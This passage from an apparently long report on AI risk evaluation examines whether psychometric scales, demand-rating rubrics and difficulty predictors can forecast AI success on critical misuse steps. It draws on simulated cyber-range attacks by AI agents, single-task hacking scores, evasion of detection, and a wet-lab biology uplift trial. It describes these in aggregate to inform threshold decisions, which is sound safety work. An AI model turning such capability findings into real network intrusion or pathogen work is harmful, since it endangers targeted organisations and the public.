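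Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the 95% interval for the change ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor across 19 hard reasoning tasks accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and that parameter count explained 47% of the variation in that factor. If larger models and better training improve nearly everything, they probably also improve skills that nobody tests. A developer could then use the general trend to anticipate when a new generation of systems will become capable of a hard step.

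The same finding makes a general score less useful for comparing systems of the same generation. In Kearns's data, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after controlling for size. If all tasks loaded equally on the general factor, each loading would have fallen from 0.8 to about 0.7. The general factor remains, however. After Krakauer removed the time trend from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, down from 90%.

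A dominant factor's share of the variance also depends on how the analyst scales the scores. When Kearns applied a logistic transformation, two large factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 37% of the shared variance. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation instead raised the first factor's share to 92%. Neither side can therefore settle the dispute by citing a high or low share.

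The two views make different predictions about how often a system with lower general ability will be better at a narrow skill. Suppose one system is half a standard deviation ahead of another in general ability. If the skill has a loading of 0.99 on general ability, the system with lower general ability will be better at the skill in fewer than 1% of such pairs. With a loading of 0.9 this will happen in 23% of pairs, and with 0.7 in 36%.

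To measure this, evaluators would need many systems from the same generation and at least three hard tasks for each narrow skill, chosen before anyone sees the results. They would also need repeated runs, because a weaker system can beat a stronger one on a single task through luck or a peculiarity of that task. On CWE-bench, for example, GPT-6 Astra solved some tasks that the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 did not, but this alone does not show that a separate skill exists. If systems with higher general scores almost always did better on each group of tasks, a developer could reasonably use the general score to decide which systems need closer testing. If some systems consistently solved a whole group of tasks that systems with higher general scores failed, the score would be unsafe for that purpose, however strongly it correlated with the skill across all systems.

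None of the data sets above allows this comparison. Krumdick and colleagues used mostly short tasks with clear answers, and Zhu had only average scores for whole benchmarks.

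## Predicting success from a description of what a task demands

Every method described so far estimates an item's difficulty from the results of systems that have already attempted it. An analyst could instead rate the demands of an untested step from its description, then compare those ratings with a system's abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* is the main attempt to do this. A team led from Cambridge released it as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in *Nature* on 1 April 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes the method as a way to predict success "even on tasks it has never encountered before".

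### Rating demands on eighteen scales

The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, each covering one kind of demand. Eleven concern general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five concern fields of knowledge such as the natural sciences. The other two measure how unusual an item is and how long a fully competent person would need for it. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), with three example items per level. A nineteenth rating gives the chance that a guess would fail.

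The levels are meant to be comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve an item at level l, so level 3 corresponds to one person in 100 and level 5 to one in 10,000. An item's difficulty therefore does not depend on which AI systems have taken the test.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 of the items themselves, with three raters per item. On an index where 0.7 counts as good, agreement averaged 0.83 among the researchers and 0.86 between their agreed ratings and GPT-4o's. Agreement with GPT-4o was lowest, at 0.75, for applied sciences, which include medicine and engineering. The researchers attribute some of the disagreements among themselves to items beyond their expertise. They guaranteed only three items per level on each scale, so the check is weak for the highest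 ratings.

They then ran 15 language models on all the items. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they kept only the items on which no other demand was rated higher, plotted the model's success rate at each level of the scale, and fitted a logistic curve. The model's ability was the level at which the curve crossed 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model, had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge.

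The 18 abilities make up a model's profile. If a model has an ability of 2 on a scale and an item demands level 4, the analyst can predict failure and say why. The profile uses only that model's own results, so adding other systems to the data set doesn't change it.

### Forecasts for new tasks and new benchmarks

To make numerical forecasts, the researchers trained a separate random forest for each model. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each forest used an item's 19 ratings to estimate its model's chance of success. The researchers compared these forests with two predictors that used the item's text directly. One was a random forest that used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), and the other was a small Llama model fine-tuned for the purpose.

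The table gives two measures for each predictor, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. The first is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second, in brackets, is the calibration error, the average gap between forecast and actual success rates after sorting the forecasts into ten equal bands.

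| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model separated successes from failures as well as the demand ratings did. The ratings' advantage grew as the items became less familiar, which is good evidence that the ratings describe something general about tasks.

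On new benchmarks, the forecasts got worse mainly for reasoning models. The AUC for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The researchers attribute the decline to gaps in the training data's coverage of possible demands and a shortage of items hard enough to challenge the best models.

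Some of the predictive power has little to do with particular skills. A random forest that used only the ratings for unusualness, length and guessability still reached an AUC of 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks.

The low calibration errors are less reassuring for a critical step because the lowest band contains every forecast from 0% to 10%. A predictor could give the same forecast for steps with a 0.2% chance of success and steps with an 8% chance, and still show no calibration error.

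### The open-ended top level

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns expertise that perhaps a few hundred people have. By the rule of thumb, about 800,000 people worldwide could solve an item at level 5, while a step that only 300 people could complete would be at about level 8. Both receive the rating 5+, so the ratings cannot distinguish between them.

The researchers acknowledge that they had very few high-quality items at 5+ and propose a second rubric that would divide this category into levels from 5 to 10+. This rubric would separate the two steps in the example. Evaluators would still need items at levels 6 to 10 to learn how quickly success falls along the new part of the scale.

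Even the battery's highest-level items are not very hard compared with a critical step. The battery has 699 items at level 5 in natural-science knowledge, about 4% of the total, and Llama-3.1-405B solved nearly 40% of them. The best models' success rates were still well above zero at level 5.

Above that level, the fitted curves depend on the assumption that success falls to zero at level 20. The researchers added this as an imaginary data point and gave it half of the total weight in the fit. Small differences in success at level 5 then greatly change the predictions for higher levels. If a system succeeds half the time at level 4.3, a logistic curve that also passes through 38% at level 5 gives a 7% chance of success at level 8, while one that passes through 30% at level 5 gives 1%.

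The random forest cannot extrapolate. Each tree predicts the average result of the training items that followed the same branches, so a forest trained on ratings up to 5 would treat a rating of 8 like a 5. Logistic regression can extrapolate, but its AUC for o1 on new benchmarks was only 0.61.

Like the tests on METR's tasks, the researchers' tests withheld whole tasks and benchmarks without regard to difficulty. Some benchmarks, such as the chemistry benchmark ChemLLMBench, have demands that overlap little with the others, so predicting them probably took some extrapolation, but the table's averages don't show these cases separately. Training on levels 0 to 4 and predicting level 5 would test extrapolation to harder tasks more directly.

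A critical step may also depend on one extreme demand, and a forecast that combines many demands can give that one too little weight. The researchers' simple formula needs no training. It converts the gap between ability and demand on each of 18 scales into a probability of success, then takes a generalized mean of those probabilities and the chance of a lucky guess. If a system exceeds 17 of a task's demands by three levels but falls four levels short on the eighteenth, and guessing can't succeed, that shortfall alone implies a 2% chance of success. The formula gives 67% at the setting with the best AUC. The random forest could learn that one unmet demand is enough to cause failure, but only from training items where this happened.

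### Work that the rubrics leave out

The rubrics cover only text. An analyst could use them to rate the knowledge and reasoning behind a laboratory step, but the rubrics have no scale for manual skill or for seeing that something has gone wrong. The researchers also excluded tasks that require long answers or have several valid ones, because automatic graders handle these badly, and they included few tasks that involve acting and adapting over time. The length rating captures some of what makes long work hard, but the data don't show how well it predicts success on a task that takes days, during which a system may make and repair mistakes.

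Moderation filters could also make dangerous steps difficult to rate. The researchers discarded 0.9% of their items because GPT-4o gave no usable rating, in some cases because OpenAI's filters had flagged the item. A frank description of a dangerous step is much more likely to trigger such filters than an exam question.

Success can also depend on a system's tendencies, such as its caution. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) extended the rubric method to four tendencies, including risk aversion and willingness to answer when unsure. Too much or too little of a tendency can cause failure, so they multiply two logistic curves to give each item a range of the tendency in which success is likely. Combining tendencies with abilities predicted success better than using either alone. They wrote easy items so that ability would not limit performance,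 which leaves open how much tendencies matter on hard ones. Still, if a cautious system fails a dangerous task, it may have the ability to do it.

### Human completion time as a measure of difficulty

An analyst who cannot rate a step's demands might still be able to estimate how long an expert would need for it. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) related this time to difficulty on an IRT scale. They fitted a two-parameter model to results from several benchmarks, including 170 METR tasks with human completion times. They expected difficulty to be linear in the logarithm of time, because ability appeared to rise steadily while the length of tasks that systems could complete grew exponentially. On the METR tasks, a straight line explained 81% of the variance, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

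The relationship also held on other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, 92% of the predicted times were between half and twice the fastest human solution time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, the predictions matched human time categories better than direct estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 based on the task descriptions.

Liu and colleagues predicted human time from the results of AI systems. For an untested step, the analyst has to do the reverse and predict difficulty from an estimated human time. A line that explains 81% of the variance leaves a typical error of 0.44 standard deviations in difficulty, even if the time estimate is exact. In their tests on Cybench, Liu and colleagues also dropped every task that no model had solved, and these are the cases of most interest.

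Even a correct estimate of a task's difficulty can't give a system's probability of success without an estimate of the task's discrimination. The fitted discrimination was 3.92 for METR's tasks and 1.10 for GDPval's professional tasks. Suppose a step's difficulty is one unit above a system's ability, so the step takes a person about 2.26 times as long as a task the system completes half the time. The system's chance of success is 2% if the step resembles METR's tasks and 25% if it resembles GDPval's.

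Scarce expertise is a more basic problem for this approach. METR's times are for people who already know the field. A step that only a few hundred people could do at all might take one of them an afternoon, and a measure based on completion time would rate it as no harder than any other task of that length.

### Predicting difficulty without trial runs

A computer might be able to estimate a task's difficulty directly from the task. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tried this in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, using 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks for AI agents in areas including software, web navigation and cybersecurity. They fitted a Rasch model to the results of 497 agents to estimate each task's difficulty, then tried to predict that estimate from information available before any agent attempted the task.

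The researchers' most useful single signal was a small language model's uncertainty about each next word or word fragment as it read Claude Sonnet 4.6's written reasoning about a task. They combined this with other features, such as the structure of the task description, to predict each task's difficulty. The predicted and fitted difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.40 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.225 when the benchmark was new. A different regression method raised the correlation on new benchmarks to 0.295 and put 60% of pairs of tasks in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

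The gain is modest, and this step is untested. If task difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 logits, a predictor that has a correlation of 0.225 with difficulty reduces the typical error only from 2 logits to about 1.95. Krsteski and Meyer also measured difficulty relative to other tasks in the same benchmark, so their method can suggest which of two tasks is harder, but it does not place a new kind of task on the same scale as a system's ability.

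A description can also omit what makes a task hard. The predicted difficulty of one software problem was close to average, but agents succeeded only 9% of the time. An OpenAI audit had found that the problem statement lacked necessary information. In a real pathway, the missing information might be practical knowledge that specialists seldom write down.

### Default values for untested items

IRT can predict success on new questions if the analyst adds a rule for setting their parameters. The linear logistic test model (1973) calculates a question's difficulty as a weighted sum of its demands, with weights estimated from questions that people or systems have already answered. Liu and colleagues describe newer versions that predict difficulty from a question's embedding or by having language models imitate students of different abilities.

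When a rule doesn't cover some property of an item, the analyst uses a neutral value. The weighted sum includes no difficulty beyond the item's listed demands. The formula in *General Scales* gives every demand a discrimination of 1. Krsteski and Meyer center their prior for difficulty on zero, so a task with no results would keep a difficulty of zero.

AUC can overstate how well such defaults predict success. Krsteski and Meyer gave every task the same difficulty and still obtained an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones whatever the task. Using each benchmark's average difficulty raised the AUC to 0.81, although an average does not distinguish harder from easier tasks within a benchmark. Each predictor in *General Scales* covers a single model, so differences between models cannot inflate its score, but differences in average difficulty between benchmarks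 still can.

A default that assigns average difficulty to every new item is accurate for typical items, but its error grows as an item's difficulty moves further from that average. Suppose difficulties average 0, discrimination is 1, and a system has ability 2. The default gives the system an 88% chance of success on any new item. If the item's true difficulty is 6, the chance is actually 1.8%, so the default greatly overstates the risk.

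An analyst who knows that the step is specialized might instead use the average difficulty of specialized tasks. If that average is 6, the forecast becomes 1.8%. But if this step has a difficulty of only 2, perhaps because it is much easier for AI systems than for people, the true chance is 50% and the forecast understates a serious danger. The analyst cannot tell which error is more likely without evidence about the step itself.

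Fitting a weak predictor to ordinary items pulls its estimates toward the average, so it works much like a default value. If the predictor is linearly related to difficulty with a correlation of 0.225, a task three standard deviations harder than average would typically be predicted to be only 0.15 standard deviations harder than average.

### Items whose difficulty can be calculated

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, avoids estimating difficulty from past results by constructing items around known solutions. Each item in this test, which revives his C-test from 1998, is a sequence to continue, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The rule here is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. The item's difficulty in bits is

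Kt = min { c(p) + log₂ τ(p) }

where p is a rule, written in words, that produces the right continuation. The cost c(p) is lower for rules that a reference language model considers likely after seeing the start of the sequence, and τ(p) is the number of tokens the model uses to apply the rule. The minimum is over all such rules. In theory, each extra bit doubles the effort of an exhaustive search for the answer. To keep the answer unambiguous, the test requires every rule of similar cost that fits the visible part to give the same continuation.

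An examiner can certify an item that no existing system can solve. In a first trial with twelve language models, difficulty and success had a rank correlation of −0.79, and the models' abilities correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. A reference model with only 14 billion parameters was enough to calculate the difficulties. Hernández-Orallo reports that items can be certified up to about 190 bits beyond what the strongest model can solve.

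The calculated difficulty is an upper limit, because nobody can check every possible rule. If a system finds a simpler rule than the examiner did, the item is easier than calculated. The calculation also assumes that what the reference model assigns a high probability tends to be easy for other systems.

This method could supply large numbers of very hard items with known relative difficulty, which ordinary benchmarks lack. Researchers could use them to check whether success rates follow a logistic curve when success is rare, at least for finding patterns in sequences. Placing a critical step on the same scale is much harder. The analyst would have to know the solution, express it as instructions that a language model can carry out, and show that one bit of difficulty means the same in the step as in a sequence puzzle. The calculation is impossible for hands-on work, because a language model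 cannot carry out the instructions.

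## What happened when whole pathways were tested

Evaluators can build a safe version of a whole pathway and count how often an AI system, or a person using one, completes it. They then don't need to estimate the difficulty of each step. These tests are slow and expensive, so few exist. The most informative are the simulated network attacks of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a laboratory trial in which 153 novices worked with or without AI. In both cases, the AI models also have scores on separate questions or tasks, which can be compared with the whole-pathway results.

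### Two simulated network attacks

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks that an AI agent tries to take over without human help. The Last Ones, which Anterola and colleagues use, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes), GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

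A count of steps can overstate how close a system is to finishing. The best single run on The Last Ones completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours. The other ten would take about 8 hours, an average of 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes for the steps the model completed. The 14-hour total is uncertain, since AISI's later posts put it at about 20 hours.

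The results also depend on the token budget. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The operator needs no technical skill to raise it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. A system that fails with a small budget may therefore succeed for someone willing to spend a little more.

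In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run of The Last Ones. With 100 million tokens, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across the ten, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average.

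Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the sections that involve ordinary computer systems, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. An analyst who had assumed that the industrial steps were the critical ones would have misread the result.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) then finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, the 95% interval is about 26% to 88% for six successes and 7% to 65% for three, so the improvement on The Last Ones could be chance. The Cooling Tower result is more striking because no model had completed that range before, and the best result on it rose from three steps to all seven within a few months.

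### High scores on single tasks

AISI also tests models on self-contained tasks that require finding and exploiting a weakness in one target. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

This score does not predict the result on The Last Ones well. An analyst who took 73% as the chance of finishing the attack would overstate the first checkpoint's success rate by a factor of more than two. An analyst who treated every step as an expert-level task and multiplied the 32 chances together would get about 0.004%, which is thousands of times too low. If all the steps were equally hard, a completion rate of 30% would require a 96% chance of success on each. Most of the steps must therefore be easier for the model than an expert-level task, or the model must often recover from failed attempts, and probably both.

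A small improvement on every step is enough to change the outcome. Under the same assumption of equal steps, raising pathway completion from 30% to 60% requires raising the success rate on each step from 96.3% to 98.4%, an increase of 0.87 logits. An evaluator would need a very large number of single tasks to measure that difference reliably.

The contrast is sharper for AISI's longest single tasks, six of which would take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Yet GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts. Without the cap, models succeed so often on AISI's single tasks that AISI cannot calculate the models' time horizons. With the cap, AISI can still use time horizons to compare models over time, but they understate what the models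 can do.

Two systems with the same score on single tasks can also get different distances through an attack. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on 70 single tasks, at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and overall got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the single tasks but did worse on the range than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model.

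AISI treats these comparisons as weaker evidence than the single-task results because it has only a few ranges. It also points out that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't keep planning and working for long enough. In the first case that step is critical, and a human partner who could do it might rescue the attempt, but the same partner would help much less in the second case.

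The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, tested two OpenAI models on both kinds of task. The figures from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* are average success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
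| Whole multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

The newer model scored six percentage points higher than the older one on the network tasks and 32 points higher on the whole scenarios. Scores on the single tasks were already too close to the maximum to show the full improvement.

Scores for evading detection hardly moved while the others rose, as would be expected of a separate narrow skill in the factor models discussed earlier. The three groups contain only 22 single tasks in total, so this is one suggestive case. It matters for the ranges because The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. An agent can therefore complete them without being able to evade detection, a skill that might be critical against a company that watches its network.

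Irregular also gave the two models 226 challenges on real software and hardware, which it had grouped by predicted difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any in the top group, labelled "Elite". The predictions therefore identified a group that was too hard for both models. Below that group, predicted difficulty had almost no relation to GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate, and GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. The people who made these predictions test AI systems on such tasks professionally, so anyone who has to guess the difficulty of a critical step could make similar errors.

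### A hardened network

AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. These results put 95% lower limits of about 78% and 76% on the two success rates, though leaving out unfinished runs may overstate GPT-6 Astra's. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold out "for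 a lot longer".

The result does not mean the models would succeed against any well-defended company. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. The range had automated protection but no person or AI system responding to the attack, the models' safeguards were off, and the network was small and, unusually, had no cloud services. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI noted that larger budgets, better software around the model or a human guiding it could improve the results.

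A high score on single tasks can be a poor predictor of performance on a whole pathway. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on Irregular's network tasks but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the network tasks and succeeded at Zero Energy in every run that finished. The tests come from different organizations and are not strictly comparable, but the scores of 94% and 100% alone would have given an analyst no reason to expect such a large difference on Zero Energy.

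### The Active Site trial

In biology, the best evidence on a whole sequence comes from Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 77 had the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Three of the five laboratory tasks formed a core sequence that modelled the production of a virus.

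Strong benchmark results had raised expectations. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to the AI group, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, which published an account by one of the people who ran the trial.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there was none.

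The AI group did better at the intermediate stages. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. These 21 results are far from independent, so they are weaker evidence than the count suggests. The steps in each task come in order, and a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead at every later step. The one exception was the final completion of a core task. This could be because AI helped people past the early obstacles but not the hardest one, though so few people finished that it could easily be chance.

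AI helped most clearly with cell culture, the core task that novices found easiest. With AI, 69% of participants succeeded, compared with 55% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference.

### Why the average does not settle the hardest task

Because few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

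This average could result from very different effects on the hardest task. Suppose AI multiplies the success rate by 1.1 on four tasks and by 3.9 on the hardest. The geometric mean of the five ratios, the usual average for quantities that multiply, is 1.42. It is also 1.42 if AI multiplies the success rate by 1.55 on the four tasks and has no effect on the hardest. If the hardest task limits the whole pathway, AI would almost quadruple the chance of success in the first case and leave it nearly unchanged in the second.

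The trial's data on its harder tasks cannot distinguish such cases well, because few people in either group succeeded. The model therefore uses partial pooling, which moves each task's estimate toward the average of all the tasks, especially where data are sparse. This is a sensible way to estimate a typical effect, but it means that much of the estimate for the hardest task comes from easier ones. The upper limit of 2.62 for a new task likewise assumes that the task resembles the five in the trial.

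The effect of a ratio also depends on how many people would complete the step without AI. A ratio of 1.42 raises a 40% success rate to 57%, and a 0.1% success rate to 0.14%. If nobody could complete the step without AI, no ratio can describe the effect of the first success, because any multiple of zero is zero.

### People using models from mid-2025

The trial measured what novices achieved with the models, so its results depend on both. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have analyzed photographs of their work. Heavier users of the models did no better in cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The novices may also have lacked an expert's ability to recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

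*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND analyzed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. A lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice, was therefore not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the 5.2% figure is weaker evidence of what novices could do now.

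The trial could overstate or understate the risk of real misuse. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, so a real attempt would face further obstacles. But a determined person could spend more than eight weeks learning to use the models, and other people could build tools that make the models more useful. METR mentions both possibilities and warns against judging risk from such a trial alone. The trial also covered only one kind of actor, so it is much less informative about a team of experts who need help with a single step.

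### What forecasters expected of the trial

Before the results were known to anyone outside the trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts for completing the core sequence:

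| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work and made the least accurate predictions, although there were only 17 of them. They mainly overestimated novices in general, expecting 30% to succeed even without AI. An expert who rates the difficulty of a critical step for a risk assessment could make the same mistake, which in this case would have overstated the danger.

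After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Half of them gave a figure between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, a range of 1.5 percentage points, or about one person in a group of 77. They seem to have relied heavily on the first result, even though its margin of error was much wider than that range and the models tested gave worse advice than current ones.

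The forecasters also estimated the chance of a large outbreak caused by people, whether by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate would have roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%, if a repeat of the trial had shown a fivefold advantage from AI. If every such outbreak depended on novices completing these tasks, the increase should have been closer to fivefold, so the forecasters evidently thought that much of the risk came from other people or depended on other steps.

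### Forecasting cyber scores from general capability

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict future scores on the Cybench cybersecurity challenges from models' general ability, which they measured by ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. They extended the trend in the best models' ratings over time, then used a logistic curve to convert ratings into Cybench scores. As in the Epoch Capabilities Index, the curve describes a whole benchmark rather than a single item.

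The researchers forecast that by January 2026 the best models would score 55% on Cybench with a simple setup and 66% with the best publicly known setups. The gap between setups can be much larger. On a software benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the researchers' simple tools and 62% with the best public system built around it.

Tests on past data gave the method some support. Using 38 models and six ordinary benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues predicted later models' scores from earlier results. The typical error was 14.6 percentage points when they used only a model's release date, 8.0 with its Arena rating, and 6.8 with a general factor drawn from the other benchmarks. Knowing a new model's general capability therefore helps considerably in predicting its average scores. But when they forecast the ratings as well, the error for the best models was 9.5 points, again far too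 large for a critical step.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for the gains from letting models use more computation while working on a task. Progress on AISI's cyber tasks suggests that the warning was justified. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's tasks differ from Cybench's, so these results do not establish how accurate the 55% and 66% forecasts were, but they show that a trend fitted to earlier cyber results underestimated progress within months.

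Forecasters expected AI to help far more in the laboratory trial than it did, whereas in cybersecurity, trends fitted to past results underestimated how well the next models would perform. One plausible reason for the difference is that an AI agent can carry out every step of a simulated network attack itself and immediately see whether it worked, while in the laboratory a novice had to carry out the AI's advice. Because the errors went in opposite directions, using the error in one field to correct forecasts in the other could make them worse.

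### How much a recent failure shows

When a pathway is long, failing every attempt may not be strong evidence that a system is far from dangerous. In the earlier chain of 32 steps, a system with a 90% chance of passing each step would fail all of ten attempts about 71% of the time. A gain of one logit on every step would raise its completion rate from 3.4% to 28%, and two logits would raise it to 62%. An evaluator could therefore see one model fail every attempt and the next succeed on most of them, without a sudden jump in underlying ability.

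A pathway with a single critical step behaves differently. If a system has a 2% chance of completing that step, a gain of one logit raises the chance only to about 5%. But if the next model has learned the skill the step requires, the obstacle may disappear at once. Whether GPT-6 Astra's results on Zero Energy differed from GPT-5.6 Sol's because every step became somewhat easier or because one step stopped being an obstacle cannot be determined from AISI's counts of completed runs.

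Partial progress is a better warning than the number of completions. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps of The Last Ones with a large budget without ever finishing it, and Mythos Preview finished it soon afterward. The lead in intermediate steps in the Active Site trial might be a similar warning, but the evidence is thinner and nobody knows whether better models will turn that lead into completions. Partial progress can also mislead when the remaining steps are the hard ones. The first version of Mythos Preview could finish The Last Ones but did not solve Cooling Tower.

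### The missing direct test

Neither these studies nor the psychometric studies discussed earlier fitted a psychometric model to ordinary items and then checked its predictions on the critical steps of a misuse pathway. AISI and Irregular report single-task scores and pathway results for the same systems, but they do not use one to predict the other. Pimpale and colleagues used general ability to make predictions, but they predicted the average score on a benchmark. Active Site had advance forecasts, but these came from people's judgment.

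For this test, researchers would fit a scale to ordinary items, identify the steps they expected to be critical, and publish a predicted chance of success on each before anyone ran the pathway. Evaluators would then record every attempt at every step. If a system never reached a step in a full run, they would test that step by starting the system from there. Otherwise, the hardest late steps would have almost no data, because most attempts would end before them.

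Cybersecurity is the natural place to begin because AISI's ranges already divide attacks into steps. But there are only a few ranges, so a good result could be luck, and the researchers would need new pathways that weren't used to build the scale. In biology, each check is much slower. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new leading models came out during the trial.

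## Direct evidence on the hard steps and its use in threshold decisions

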